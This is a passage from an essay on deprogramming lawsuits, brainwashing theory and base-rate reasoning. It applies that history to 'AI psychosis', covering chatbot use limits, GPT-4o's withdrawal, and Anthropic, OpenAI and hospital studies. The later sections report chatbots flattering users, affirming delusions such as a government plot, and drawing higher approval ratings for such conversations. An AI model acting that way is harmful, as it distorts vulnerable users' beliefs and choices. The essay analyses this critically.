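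The ruling came too late for three of the five, who had recanted in their parents' custody and withdrawn from the case. Underwood's lawyers told the court that they could not find out whether she had done so freely. She seems to have had no regrets, and in 1979 she and her mother published *Hostage to Heaven*, a book about getting her out.

Judges in Minnesota were more sympathetic to parents. Susan Peterson, a 21-year-old student, had joined a group called The Way, and her grades and health had declined. In May 1976 her father collected her from college, drove her to a stranger's house and took her to a basement bedroom as she kicked and screamed. For two days she mostly lay curled up with her fingers in her ears. Then her manner changed completely. Over the next 13 days she played softball in a park, flew to Ohio and assured an FBI agent that she was safe. When her parents asked her to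 sign a paper releasing them from liability, she refused, waved down a police car, went back to her fiancé and The Way, and then sued.

In *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld a jury's finding that nobody had falsely imprisoned Peterson. The majority reasoned that The Way might have impaired her capacity to consent, but that she had recovered it during the first three days of the deprogramming, so her later cooperation settled whether she had consented. Parents who reasonably believed that a cult had damaged an adult child's judgment would not be liable for false imprisonment if the child "at some juncture assents". The majority did not recommend deprogramming, and it left in place $10,000 in punitive damages against two defendants for inflicting emotional distress.

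Two justices dissented on the imprisonment claim. Rosalie Wahl objected that Peterson's consent on the fourth day could not excuse the force used on the first. James Otis pointed out that the majority's only test of impaired judgment was whether someone had embraced an unorthodox doctrine with alarming zeal. He added that a captive might assent from exhaustion. The dissenters had the better argument. By the majority's account, Peterson had recovered her capacity to choose by the end of the 16 days, and she then chose to return to The Way.

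Eilers's captors relied on *Peterson* four years later and lost. The federal judge found that Eilers had never been free to leave, and observed that "many people would feign consent under similar circumstances". The captors also argued that they had needed to prevent his suicide. But a psychiatric social worker had interviewed Eilers three weeks before the abduction and told the family that he was not a danger to himself or anyone else. The judge held that even if they still feared for him, they should have taken him to the police or a doctor, or asked a court to commit him.

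New York's legislature passed bills in 1980 and 1981 that would have strengthened parents' legal powers by allowing conservatorships over members of such groups, but Governor Hugh Carey vetoed both. Similar bills failed in at least eight other states, including Texas, Ohio and Illinois.

### The Jason Scott case

Kathy Tonkin of Kirkland, Washington, had left a Pentecostal congregation called the Life Tabernacle Church, but her three oldest sons wanted to stay. She rang a community helpline, which led her to Shirley Landa, a volunteer contact for the Cult Awareness Network, the country's leading anti-cult organisation. Landa referred her to Rick Ross, a deprogrammer from Phoenix. Ross persuaded the two younger boys, who were 16 and 13, to leave the church. That was legal because they were minors and their mother had agreed.

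Their brother Jason Scott was 18, and he refused to leave. According to Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay*, three men seized and handcuffed him, taped his mouth shut and took him to a rented beach house more than two hours away by car. The Seattle Times' *Supreme Court Rules Against Anti-Cult Network* (1999) reports that his captors held him for five days in 1991, until he pretended to agree with them and escaped. A jury acquitted Ross of unlawful imprisonment, and two other men pleaded guilty to coercion.

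Scott then sued Ross, his helpers and the network, and in September 1995 a federal jury awarded him nearly $5 million. Accounts of the network's share differ by almost $800,000. *The Crisis of the U.S. Anti-Cult Movement* (1999), from CESNUR, an Italian centre for research on new religions, gives it as $875,000 in compensation plus $1 million in punitive damages. The Seattle Times' *New Twist In Anti-Cult Saga* (1996) says the network owed "as much as $1.8 million". In the Ninth Circuit's *Scott v. Ross* (1998), Judge Alex Kozinski puts the compensation at $87,500, for a total of $1,087,500. Kozinski's figure is the one to use, because the higher ones appear to include the jury's whole compensatory award, of which the network owed a tenth.

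The judgment pushed the network into bankruptcy. In June 1996 a trustee changed the locks on its offices, and he later sold its name, logo and telephone number for $20,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawyer Buys Rights to Anti-Cult Organization*. The buyer was a member of the Church of Scientology, a bitter enemy of the network, and Scott's lawyer, Kendrick Moxon, was a prominent Scientologist. After the sale, families who called the old number for advice about cults reached the new owners.

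The award against the kidnappers is easy to justify. The award against the network is more debatable, and an appeal panel upheld it by only two votes to one. The majority relied on evidence that Landa was acting for the network and that its volunteers routinely sent callers to deprogrammers. Kozinski, writing for seven judges who wanted the full court to rehear the case, wrote that the network had not known of the abduction and had an official policy against illegal deprogramming. He thought courts should not destroy an advocacy group over one unpaid volunteer's referral. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1999. The religious historian Gordon Melton told Religion News Service (1996) that the judgment would cut the lines of communication on which deprogramming depended, and involuntary deprogramming did largely disappear from the United States.

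Scott left the Pentecostal church voluntarily. In December 1996 he reconciled with his mother, dismissed Moxon, and settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's time as a consultant. Moxon then told two courts that the network's supporters had coerced Scott into changing his mind.

### Confinement in Japan

Deprogramming continued for longer in Japan, where families of Unification Church members confined them in apartments, often with help from Protestant ministers and former members. Toru Goto's relatives took him in 1995 and held him for more than 12 years, until February 2008. Prosecutors charged no one, but Goto sued, and in 2014 the Tokyo High Court ordered his relatives and other participants to pay him about 22 million yen. The church says that, by its own count, families have abducted more than 4,000 of its members since the 1960s. The UN Human Rights Committee expressed concern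 to Japan about such reports in 2014.

In 2004, the Japanese psychiatrists Keiko Ikemoto and Masakazu Nakamura published a case of post-traumatic stress disorder after a forced deprogramming. A single case can't show how common such injuries are, but it isn't surprising that long confinement by one's own family would cause them.

### Why no answer could refute the diagnosis

Deprogrammers usually believed that they were restoring the captive's real will, not forcing her to change religion. Once they had assumed that her will was missing, they could fit anything she did into the theory, including behavior that a person with a working will might show in the same situation.

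| What the captive does | How a deprogrammer explains it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Says she joined freely | The group has trained her to say so | She did join freely |
| Screams or refuses to listen | The group has taught her to fear outsiders | Strangers have locked her in a basement |
| Gives up her beliefs | Her own mind has returned | She has changed her mind, or wants to go home |
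| Later rejoins the group | The group has recaptured her | She still believes in it, or loves someone there |

This is an error about probability, because an answer is evidence for a diagnosis only if people who have the condition are more likely to give it than people who don't. Suppose 95 per cent of members who had lost their will would insist that they were free, and 95 per cent of willing members would too. A parent who was 50 per cent sure that the group controlled his daughter should still be 50 per cent sure after hearing her say she is free. Recanting in a locked room is also weak evidence, because willing believers will do it to get out, as Eilers and Scott did. So the deprogrammers' confidence had to come from something else, mostly their opinion of the group.

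No test could rule out the diagnosis of brainwashing, so families could apply it to nearly any commitment they disliked. In 1980 the parents of Susan Wirth, a 35-year-old San Francisco teacher, paid $27,000 to have her deprogrammed from left-wing politics. Her captors gagged her and handcuffed her to a bed for two weeks, but she kept her opinions. The next year another family paid $8,000 to have their daughter, Stephanie Riethmiller, taken away to end her relationship with a woman. Moxon, on the opposite side of the debate, did much the same when he made his claim about Scott's change of heart, although he had just lost Scott as a client and may have had other reasons for making it.

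A person's account of her own mind can still be wrong. People with dementia or mania often insist that nothing is wrong with them. But a doctor can support those diagnoses with evidence that does not depend on the patient's agreement, such as whether she can remember what day it is or has slept this week. The *Katz* judges asked for that kind of evidence when they required proof that a person could not feed, clothe or house herself. The test is narrow and would miss someone who could meet those needs but was giving all her money to a fraudster, though a court could examine the fraudster's conduct instead.

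### Exit counselling

As the lawsuits mounted, many deprogrammers turned to what they called exit counselling. The counsellor offers much the same information about the group, but the member agrees to the meeting and can walk out. Much of the work is with the family, who have to restore friendly contact before the counsellor meets the member. Langone estimated in 1993 that exit counselling typically cost $2,000 to $4,000, and a deprogramming at least $10,000.

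Critics of the brainwashing theory had also wanted a voluntary alternative to deprogramming, but a less partisan one. At the end of the 1970s the psychologist Dick Anthony proposed counselling sessions that would cover both the new religions and members' reasons for joining them, without trying to make anyone leave. He described a plan to set up such a programme at a centre in Berkeley.

There is little evidence about how well exit counselling works, because researchers never randomly assigned families to it. Its main advantage, whatever its success rate, is that the member can leave the room, so her decision to stay and listen and any conclusions she reaches afterwards are some evidence of what she thinks.

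The nearest good evidence comes from alcohol treatment. In a 1999 trial, William Miller and colleagues randomly assigned 130 relatives and friends of drinkers who refused help to one of three programmes. When relatives and friends learned to improve their daily dealings with the drinker and suggest treatment at a good moment, 64 per cent of the drinkers entered treatment. The figure was 30 per cent when they prepared a surprise confrontation and 13 per cent when they learned to detach themselves. The trial involved drinkers rather than religious converts, and people who enter treatment do not always recover. Still, the result counts against the assumption that families who avoid confrontation are giving up.

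### Responses to chatbot users

Families who fear that a chatbot has taken over someone's mind face a similar choice, though deprogramming by abduction does not seem to have returned. They argue, read the logs, take away a phone, or ask a doctor or the police for help. They repeat the deprogrammers' mistake if they would accept nothing as a sign that they were wrong. A woman who tells her husband that he has not slept for four days and has spent their savings is relying on facts that he can dispute. But if he says he enjoys talking to the chatbot and she takes that as proof that it controls him, he has no way to persuade her otherwise.

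Families of chatbot users have one advantage over parents of the 1970s, because many chatbot-associated delusions concern things that outsiders can check. The *Katz* judges doubted that anyone could establish a truth against which to measure religious deception. A new mathematical theory, however, can be checked by a mathematician. Allan Brooks gave up his theory after consulting another chatbot, without being confined.

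Emergency care for acute psychosis is different from deprogramming, even when the patient objects just as strongly. The criteria vary by state, but American law generally allows doctors to hold someone only if a mental disorder makes him dangerous or unable to meet his basic needs. They don't have to decide whether a chatbot caused the disorder. In California the first hold lasts up to 72 hours, and a patient held longer can challenge his detention before a judge. A patient who is safe to go home should be released even if he still thinks his chatbot is conscious.

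Two features of psychiatric practice could bring back the old reasoning. Doctors often treat a patient's denial of illness as a symptom, called lack of insight. That is reasonable when other signs have established the illness, but circular when the denial is a large part of the case for it. California has also widened its definition of grave disability since *Katz*. A 2023 law added people who cannot keep themselves safe or obtain necessary medical care, and extended the definition to severe addiction to drugs or alcohol. The law does not mention chatbots, and applying it to someone who merely spends all day talking to one would still require a mental disorder, which heavy use alone is not.

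The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that are ordinary in the person's own culture or subculture, such as articles of religious faith. This exclusion protected members of the Unification Church from being diagnosed as delusional, because they shared their beliefs with the people around them. A man who has worked out a private revelation with a chatbot has no such community, so doctors can call his belief delusional with less risk of treating a religion as an illness. The distinction will get harder to draw if users with similar revelations find one another online.

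Companies have mostly responded with limits on use. In August 2025 OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions, and that November the companion company Character.AI stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Neither measure requires anyone to judge that a particular user has lost his will. The reminders go to everyone who talks for a long time, and the age limit depends on age, as the law did when it treated Scott differently from his brothers. OpenAI also started moving some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model. This requires a judgment about the user that will sometimes be wrong, but a misjudged user gets a different reply and can still close the program.

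OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o affected far more people. The model had a warm, flattering manner, and when the company first replaced it, with GPT-5 in August 2025, protests forced it to bring GPT-4o back. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that he did not want ChatGPT to reinforce delusions in fragile users, but that most people could tell fiction from reality and he wanted to treat adults as adults. In January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and they protested again.

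OpenAI said it withdrew GPT-4o because of low demand, a reason that involves no theory about users' minds. Observers reason as the deprogrammers did when they treat the protests as proof that GPT-4o had captured its users. People also complain when a favourite café closes or a good therapist retires. Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that some users had built their work around it and others had become attached to it as a companion. She also found that the loss of choice did much to turn private complaints into a collective protest. Some of those attachments may well have been harmful, but we can't tell which from angry posts.

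Asking the same people again later would be more informative. OpenAI removed GPT-4o for everyone on the same day, regardless of how they were doing, so researchers can compare heavy users' sleep, work and time with friends before that date and some months after it. If most were doing better without the model, that would be evidence against it, even if they still wanted it back.

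## Rates of effect among everyone exposed

To judge how powerful an influence is, a researcher needs to know the denominator, which is the number of people exposed to it, and the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs regardless of the suspected cause. A group that wins over 40 of the 50 people it approaches has a strong influence on people, while one that wins over 40 out of 100,000 may have no unusual power at all. Interviews with the 40 could sound the same in both cases.

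For religious groups, the base rate of joining was close to zero, since hardly anyone became a full-time follower of Sun Myung Moon without first meeting his followers. Psychosis is different because people developed it long before chatbots existed.

### Counting everyone at the workshops

Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, obtained a denominator for rates of effect in the Unification Church. In the 1970s, a member asked whether she would like to study the church. Barker (2011), in *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, recalls that it took about two years to start on her own terms. She wanted independent funding and a complete list of British members so that she could choose interviewees at random.

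Barker then tracked more than 1,000 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area during 1979. The brainwashing supposedly happened at these workshops. Fewer than 10 per cent of the guests joined for more than a week, and fewer than 4 per cent still belonged after two years. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time and interviewed members, usually for eight hours or more. BRIN, an online catalogue of British religious statistics, lists questionnaire samples of 224 members, 217 workshop guests and 1,621 people who had applied to attend.

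The psychiatrist Marc Galanter published a similar but smaller American study in 1980. Of the 104 potential recruits he followed, fewer than 9 per cent (about nine people) joined for more than a week and fewer than 6 per cent (about six) stayed for more than a year. With numbers this small, chance alone could have put the second figure anywhere from about 3 to 12 per cent, so the study is useful mainly because it agrees with Barker's.

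Barker had attended conferences that the church paid for and had signed the 1987 brief against Margaret Singer's testimony, so she was not a neutral party by the time courts heard about her figures. The church also stood to gain from a low conversion rate. But Singer accepted in a 1984 deposition that the figures were generally valid.

The high turnover also explains a disagreement about the church's size. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the chair of a British anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could have been right, because most recruits soon left.

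### Whether a low rate rules out coercion

In the 1987 brief, the American Psychological Association and its fellow signatories argued that such figures refuted the charge of coercion. They wrote that scientists can't observe free will, so they should look at the range of things people do under a given pressure. A few people give money to a healthy beggar, while most people pay a mugger with a knife, so the signatories considered armed robbery coercive and begging not very coercive. More than 90 per cent of the church's guests did not join, although they were presumably more open to its message than the general public.

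This argument refutes the claim that the workshops were irresistible, but it works less well as a general test of coercion. Suppose a blackmailer writes to 1,000 strangers, threatening to reveal their affairs, and 40 of them pay. By the brief's measure, he is more like the beggar than the mugger. But he coerced the 40 who paid, and the other 960 ignored him because they had no affair to hide.

The signatories saw part of this problem. They acknowledged that people with certain traits might nearly always join, and that an expert might then, in some circumstances, call the workshops coercive for those people. If 4 per cent of 1,000 guests joined for good, each guest might have had a 4 per cent chance of joining, or 40 might have been almost certain to join while the other 960 never would. Calling the 40 "susceptible" because they joined doesn't explain why they did, so to tell these cases apart,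 a researcher has to name a trait in advance and check whether people who have it join much more often.

Barker looked for such a trait and found that the guests who seemed most open to persuasion tended not to join. Barker (1986) also reported, in the research review *Religious Movements*, that psychological tests had given little evidence that converts were abnormally weak. This counts against the idea that the church succeeded mainly with fragile people, though a personality test might miss temporary loneliness. The signatories added that the shared trait might be a questing nature or a desire for community. A church that appeals to such people may simply be offering them what they want.

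Defenders of the mind-control theory thought 4 per cent was an impressive result, because only about 1 per cent of the audience at Billy Graham's revival meetings came forward, and those people then went home to their jobs and families. The two audiences are too different for a close comparison. But the base rate was so low that nearly everyone who joined did so because of the church's efforts. The workshops did change some people's lives, even though most guests chose not to join.

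### Zablocki's account of why people stay

Benjamin Zablocki, the sociologist who accused his colleagues of defending the movements they studied, thought recruitment figures were irrelevant to brainwashing. His theory, reprinted in Zablocki (2005), has no hypothesis about how groups gain members. He assumed that joining was easy and that there were always plenty of willing recruits. A group might later brainwash some of its members to turn them into what he called deployable agents, people who go on obeying when nobody is watching them.

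He thought the process resembled what Lifton and Schein had described in China and divided it into three phases. In the first, the group strips away a member's old identity. In the second, the member starts relying on the group for beliefs and comfort. In the third, a symbolic death and rebirth, the member comes to regard the new convictions as his own.

According to Zablocki, this process raises a member's exit costs, which are what she believes she would lose by leaving. He proposed measuring them by the size of the bribe it would take to make her leave. Someone who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than someone who would refuse anything under $1 million. Most of the costs are emotional or spiritual, so in practice a researcher might have to use a questionnaire. The theory predicts that the same person's exit costs will be higher after the process than before it.

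Zablocki's claims were more modest than Singer's. In *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) he called brainwashing only one of several things that can make leaving hard. He also denied that high exit costs destroy free will. He drew a comparison with battered wives, who often overestimate their exit costs and sometimes leave anyway.

The psychologist Dick Anthony replied that, if Zablocki was right, tightly controlled groups should lose members more slowly than other groups. Zablocki had acknowledged that there was no evidence of this, and Barker told Allen that the movements were worse at keeping members than other social groups. Zablocki answered that turnover is the wrong measure, because an organisation can lose most of its recruits and still have a devoted core.

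His arithmetic is sound. If 60 of every 100 recruits leave and the process works on 10 of the 40 who remain, we can't tell that from the turnover rate. But testing the theory then requires measuring individual members before and after the process, which is much harder.

A refusal of the bribe would also be hard to interpret. A happily married woman might refuse $1 million to leave her husband, and nobody would conclude that he had trapped her. Zablocki had a better test for uncritical obedience, based on when followers change their minds after a group's doctrine changes. Obedient followers always change just after the leader does, while people who sincerely agree with him sometimes change before him and sometimes after.

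Exit costs may be more useful than recruitment rates for studying chatbots, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots and most could stop without much trouble. Economists have measured something similar for social media. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Facebook users how much money they would want to stay off the site for four weeks. The median answer was about $100, and people who had spent a month away then asked for somewhat less. Researchers could ask heavy chatbot users the same question, although a high price might only mean that someone needed the chatbot for work.

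### Anthropic's count of risky conversations

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, has published one of the largest studies of how often conversations with a chatbot put users' judgment at risk. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude between December 12 and 19, 2025. They called a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that:

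- her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
- her value judgments are not true to her own values;
- her actions do not fit her values.

A conversation is disempowering if it moves the user in any of these directions. This definition avoids the old argument about free will because it does not require that she lost the ability to choose or that anyone meant to influence her.

A transcript rarely shows a user's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment rather than actual harm. They compared this to a doctor's position. She controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what he understands about his illness, so she could disempower him even if she never misuses that control.

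One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. For example, Claude might tell a user he was right about a government plot. Severe potential for distorted moral judgments or actions was rarer.

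About 1 conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The researchers did not count vulnerability as disempowerment, but they found more disempowerment potential where users were more vulnerable. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

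Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of these users had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018 per cent, the user had done something that did not fit their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The transcripts can't show whether the beliefs lasted or how much damage the messages did.

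The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. But the study could also have overcounted. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a loose standard when there are only four levels. Even a low error rate can also greatly inflate the count of something rare. If the model wrongly marked 1 ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe belief distortion, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases it counted.

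These rates are per conversation, so they don't measure the share of people affected. If severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred at random, a user who has 300 conversations a year would have about a one in five chance of encountering it at least once that year. But it probably recurs with the same users, in which case far fewer people would encounter it.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. That is a concern for any company that trains its models on users' approval. The ratings don't show that the chatbot had captured those users, because people may simply like a definite answer. But a company can't treat satisfied users as evidence that a conversation did no harm. The flagged conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't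 know why, but different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Distressed users and hospital records

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes changes to how ChatGPT handles psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reported that hundreds of thousands of users a week were thought to be at risk. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was roughly one in a thousand, or fewer.

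That figure includes users in distress for any reason. In a 2018 review, Berta Moreno-Küstner and colleagues found that about 4 people in 1,000 have a psychotic disorder at any given time. If ChatGPT's users were typical, more than 3 million of them would have had a psychotic disorder in any week of that autumn. Many would never have mentioned it to a chatbot, and some people with psychosis may avoid chatbots altogether. Still, OpenAI would have found many distressed users even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone's mental health.

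Hospital records provide a different denominator. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) gives the detailed counts. The researchers searched the notes for words related to AI, kept the patients diagnosed with psychosis, and read their records, which left 73 people. The researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of them. In 18 cases the chatbot had amplified distorted ideas the patient already had, and in 3 it seemed to have set off symptoms in someone who had none.

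Those 28 people are 0.013 per cent of all the patients and 38 per cent of the 73. Neither figure measures the risk of using a chatbot, because the records can't show how many of the 215,712 patients used one. Like the Danish search of psychiatric records, the study probably missed cases that doctors never recorded. The Danish search found apparent harm in about 0.07 per cent of patients, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but it was not limited to psychosis.

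Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61 per cent of the Vanderbilt cases involved a first episode of psychosis. Lee reports that the same was true of only about 18 per cent (3 of 17) of the patients who used chatbots in ordinary ways. People may be easier to influence when a delusion is new and they have not yet learned to doubt it. But psychiatrists tend to look harder for a cause in a first episode than in a later one, so they may have asked first-episode patients about chatbots more often.

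### A worked example with a billion users

Suppose a billion people use chatbots for a year. In a 2019 review, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and estimated that 26.6 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, 266,000 of the billion would become psychotic for the first time that year, or about 5,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many of them would have recent chatbot conversations on their phones, and some would have discussed their delusions with the chatbot. Finding 50 such people, or even 5,000, would therefore not show that chatbots raise the risk.

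If chatbots do raise the rate, an excess of only about 1,000 cases would stand out, provided the base rate were known perfectly and every case were counted. Random variation in a count like this is about the square root of the expected number of cases. That square root is 516 here, and an excess of 1,000 is about twice as large.

But nobody knows the base rate that precisely. The margin of error in the 2019 review runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or 220,000 to 317,000 cases among a billion people. If chatbots caused 40,000 cases of psychosis a year, the total would still fall within that range. Rates also vary widely by place. An earlier European study that Jongsma led found about 6 cases per 100,000 people a year in Santiago de Compostela and 46 in Paris.

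Researchers can get around this by comparing heavy users with similar people who hardly use chatbots. If the yearly rates in the two groups are r₁ and r₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

This gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the increase applies to all billion users.

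| Increase in risk | People needed in each group | Extra cases a year among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89,000 | 266,000 |
| 50% | 295,000 | 133,000 |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 26,600 |
| 1% | 590 million | 2,660 |

A large health insurer's records might be enough to detect a doubling of the risk, if they included chatbot use. Detecting a 10 per cent increase would require more people in each group than live in Denmark. Even these numbers are optimistic, because they assume that the groups differ only in their chatbot use.

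A study of all users could easily miss an effect on a susceptible minority. If chatbots made psychosis ten times as likely for one user in a hundred and did not affect the rest, the overall rate would rise by only 9 per cent, and researchers would need more than 7 million people in each group to detect the increase. If they could identify the susceptible users in advance and study only them, they would need about 4,000 in each group.

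If using chatbots raised the risk of psychosis by 10 per cent, fewer than 3 in every 100,000 users would become psychotic each year who otherwise would not have. An effect this small would not help to prove that chatbots overpower their users, but among a billion users it would amount to 26,600 people a year. The workshops Barker studied produced fewer than 40 lasting members from about 1,000 guests. At a thousandth of that rate, a chatbot with a billion users would affect up to 40,000 of them.

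In medicine, a rare harm can be reason enough to act. In 1999 the maker of RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus in infants, withdrew it after researchers linked it to a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 vaccinated babies. Part of the evidence was that cases clustered in the two weeks after a dose. Researchers could similarly check whether first episodes of psychosis cluster in the weeks after someone starts using a chatbot heavily, although heavy use may itself be an early symptom.

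Chatbot companies could avoid that problem by giving a new model to a randomly chosen group of users first. Any difference between those users and the rest that was too large to be chance would then have to come from the model. A company with 800 million weekly users could put 6.2 million in each group. But it would still be counting signs of psychosis in conversations, not diagnoses, and a more agreeable model might produce more of those signs because users felt freer to describe delusions they already had.

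## How courts and professional bodies judged the brainwashing experts

Patricia Hearst had better grounds for blaming brainwashing than any Unification Church member, but a jury still convicted her. In February 1974 the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small radical group, kidnapped Hearst, who was 19, and kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks. In April she carried a gun in one of the group's bank robberies. At her trial in 1976, her experts compared her treatment to that of prisoners in Korea, and the prosecution's psychiatrists disagreed. By 1977, no court in a reported Anglo-American case had accepted brainwashing as a defence to a crime.

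The judge in Hearst's trial let her experts testify. But when former members sued religious groups in the 1980s, much of the dispute was over whether jurors should hear such experts at all.

### The general acceptance test and *Daubert*

American judges screen expert evidence partly because jurors may trust a scientist more than they should. For most of the twentieth century, many judges used a rule from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder case in which James Alphonso Frye wanted an expert to tell the jury about a lie-detector test based on blood pressure. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to allow the testimony, holding that the principle behind such evidence must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". According to LSU Law's *The Frye Rule*, this general acceptance test became the standard in federal and state courts.

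A judge applying the test only has to find out what people in the field think, based on their articles, their testimony and the positions of their professional bodies. She does not have to decide the science herself.

The US Supreme Court gave federal judges a different standard in 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a dispute over whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Judges now consider, among other things:

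- whether anyone could test the theory and find it false;
- how often the method gives wrong answers;
- whether other scientists have reviewed the work and a journal has published it;
- whether the field generally accepts it.

Williams (2023), in *Frye v. United States*, describes the Daubert standard as more flexible than the older Frye test, while Richardson and Ginsburg (1998), in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Evidence in Light of Daubert*, consider it more rigorous. Both descriptions are fair, because Daubert lets judges admit a sound idea before most of the field accepts it and exclude a widely accepted one that nobody has tested. Many states still use the Frye test, and California, where lawyers filed the seven suits against OpenAI, has its own version.

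### The task force and the brief

The American Psychological Association set up Singer's task force in 1983. Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, quote from the founding memorandum. Its author wanted to know when psychologists should call for limits on coercive techniques to protect people. He assumed that the Unification Church, the Church of Scientology, and commercial self-improvement seminars such as est and Lifespring were already using such techniques.

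According to Introvigne's *Liar, Liar*, Singer recruited most of the panel's members herself. They included Louis West, a psychiatrist who had testified for Hearst, and Michael Langone of the American Family Foundation, an organisation critical of cults. This panel was unlikely to conclude that the problem did not exist.

Singer was also an expert witness for David Molko and Tracy Leal, the two former members who were suing the Unification Church in California. The association opposed her in that case before it had finished reviewing her report:

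- **October 31 to November 2, 1986:** The task force's parent body, the Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology, looks at the final draft. Most members think it "a good report", but they decide to get outside reviews.
- **December 8, 1986:** The association's law firm asks whether it wants to take part in the *Molko* case.
- **February 10, 1987:** Five days after a vote by its directors, the association joins the brief against Singer's theory.
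- **February 18 and March 2, 1987:** The two outside reviewers send in their comments on her report. Both are scathing.
- **March 24, 1987:** The association asks the court for permission to withdraw from the brief.
- **May 11, 1987:** The board rejects the report.

In the brief, the American Psychological Association and its fellow signatories argued that Singer's testimony failed the general acceptance test. To show that a church had overcome someone's free will, they wrote, a scientist would have to define free will, explain how surroundings affect it, and say at what point it gives way. They thought no responsible scientist would claim to be able to do this. They also cited a paper on prisoners of war that Singer had co-written under her maiden name. She had treated the prisoners' confinement and physical abuse as central to their collapse, they said, and neither was present in the church's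 camps.

The signatories went further and wrote that the scientific community had "repudiated" her assumptions, methods and conclusions. The association could hardly have known that, because its own board was still waiting for reviews of her work.

After members protested, the directors reconsidered and voted narrowly to withdraw. Fowler and Bigg (1989), the association's chief executive and a member of its legal staff, later explained that the reasons were procedural. The association told the court that endorsing the brief had been premature while the task force was still working. It said it was not endorsing the opposite view and might yet agree with the brief. Richard Ofshe, Singer's co-author, claimed that somebody had slipped the brief past the association's normal procedures, but Fowler and Bigg denied it. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that psychologists had changed their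 minds about Singer, though it does mean that the brief does not represent the association's settled view.

### What the board rejected in May 1987

The American Psychological Association (1987) rejected the task force's report in a short memorandum. The board wrote that the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" needed for the association's approval. It asked the task force's members not to circulate the report without mentioning that the board had found it unacceptable. The board added that it knew too little to take a position on "this issue".

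The board enclosed the two outside reviews. Jeffrey Fisher, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, sympathised with the task force for having to work in a field without "good, hard data". But he thought the historical section read like "hysterical ramblings", and he objected that the task force had no data for its statement that a significant percentage of cult members were clearly harmed. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa did not like the groups and thought many gurus dishonest, but he wanted psychologists to stop using the word "brainwashing" because it "does not explain anything". He wrote of persuasion techniques in general, "We just don't know, and we should admit it."

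Introvigne, who directs CESNUR, the Italian research centre on new religions, has argued that the association rejected the theory itself. In his view, the report stated the theory faithfully and completely, so rejecting the report meant rejecting the theory. The board had too little information on "this issue", which he takes to mean unethical persuasion in general. He also quotes one of the board's reviewers, Catherine Grady, who could not distinguish the supposed cult techniques from those of advertising, elementary schools and Weight Watchers.

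Amitrani and Di Marzio answer that the board rejected only one report. They point out that the task force's assignment in the 1983 memorandum was to study coercive techniques in religious groups and training seminars. In a letter to that task force, "this issue" naturally means the subject it had been studying.

Amitrani and Di Marzio's reading of the sentence is better than Introvigne's. His requires the board to have changed the subject without saying so, and a theory can be true even if a report argues for it badly. He is right that Beit-Hallahmi and Grady criticised the ideas as well as the report, but they were reviewers giving their own opinions, and the board still declined to take a position after reading their reviews. Zablocki, who believed in a version of the theory, told Amitrani and Di Marzio that the board was right to take no position, and that the task force had gone too far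 by asking the association to call brainwashing a proven fact.

In 1990 the leaders of Division 36, the association's division for psychologists of religion, took a similar position. They resolved that there was "no consensus" that enough research existed to equate coercive persuasion with what religious groups typically did.

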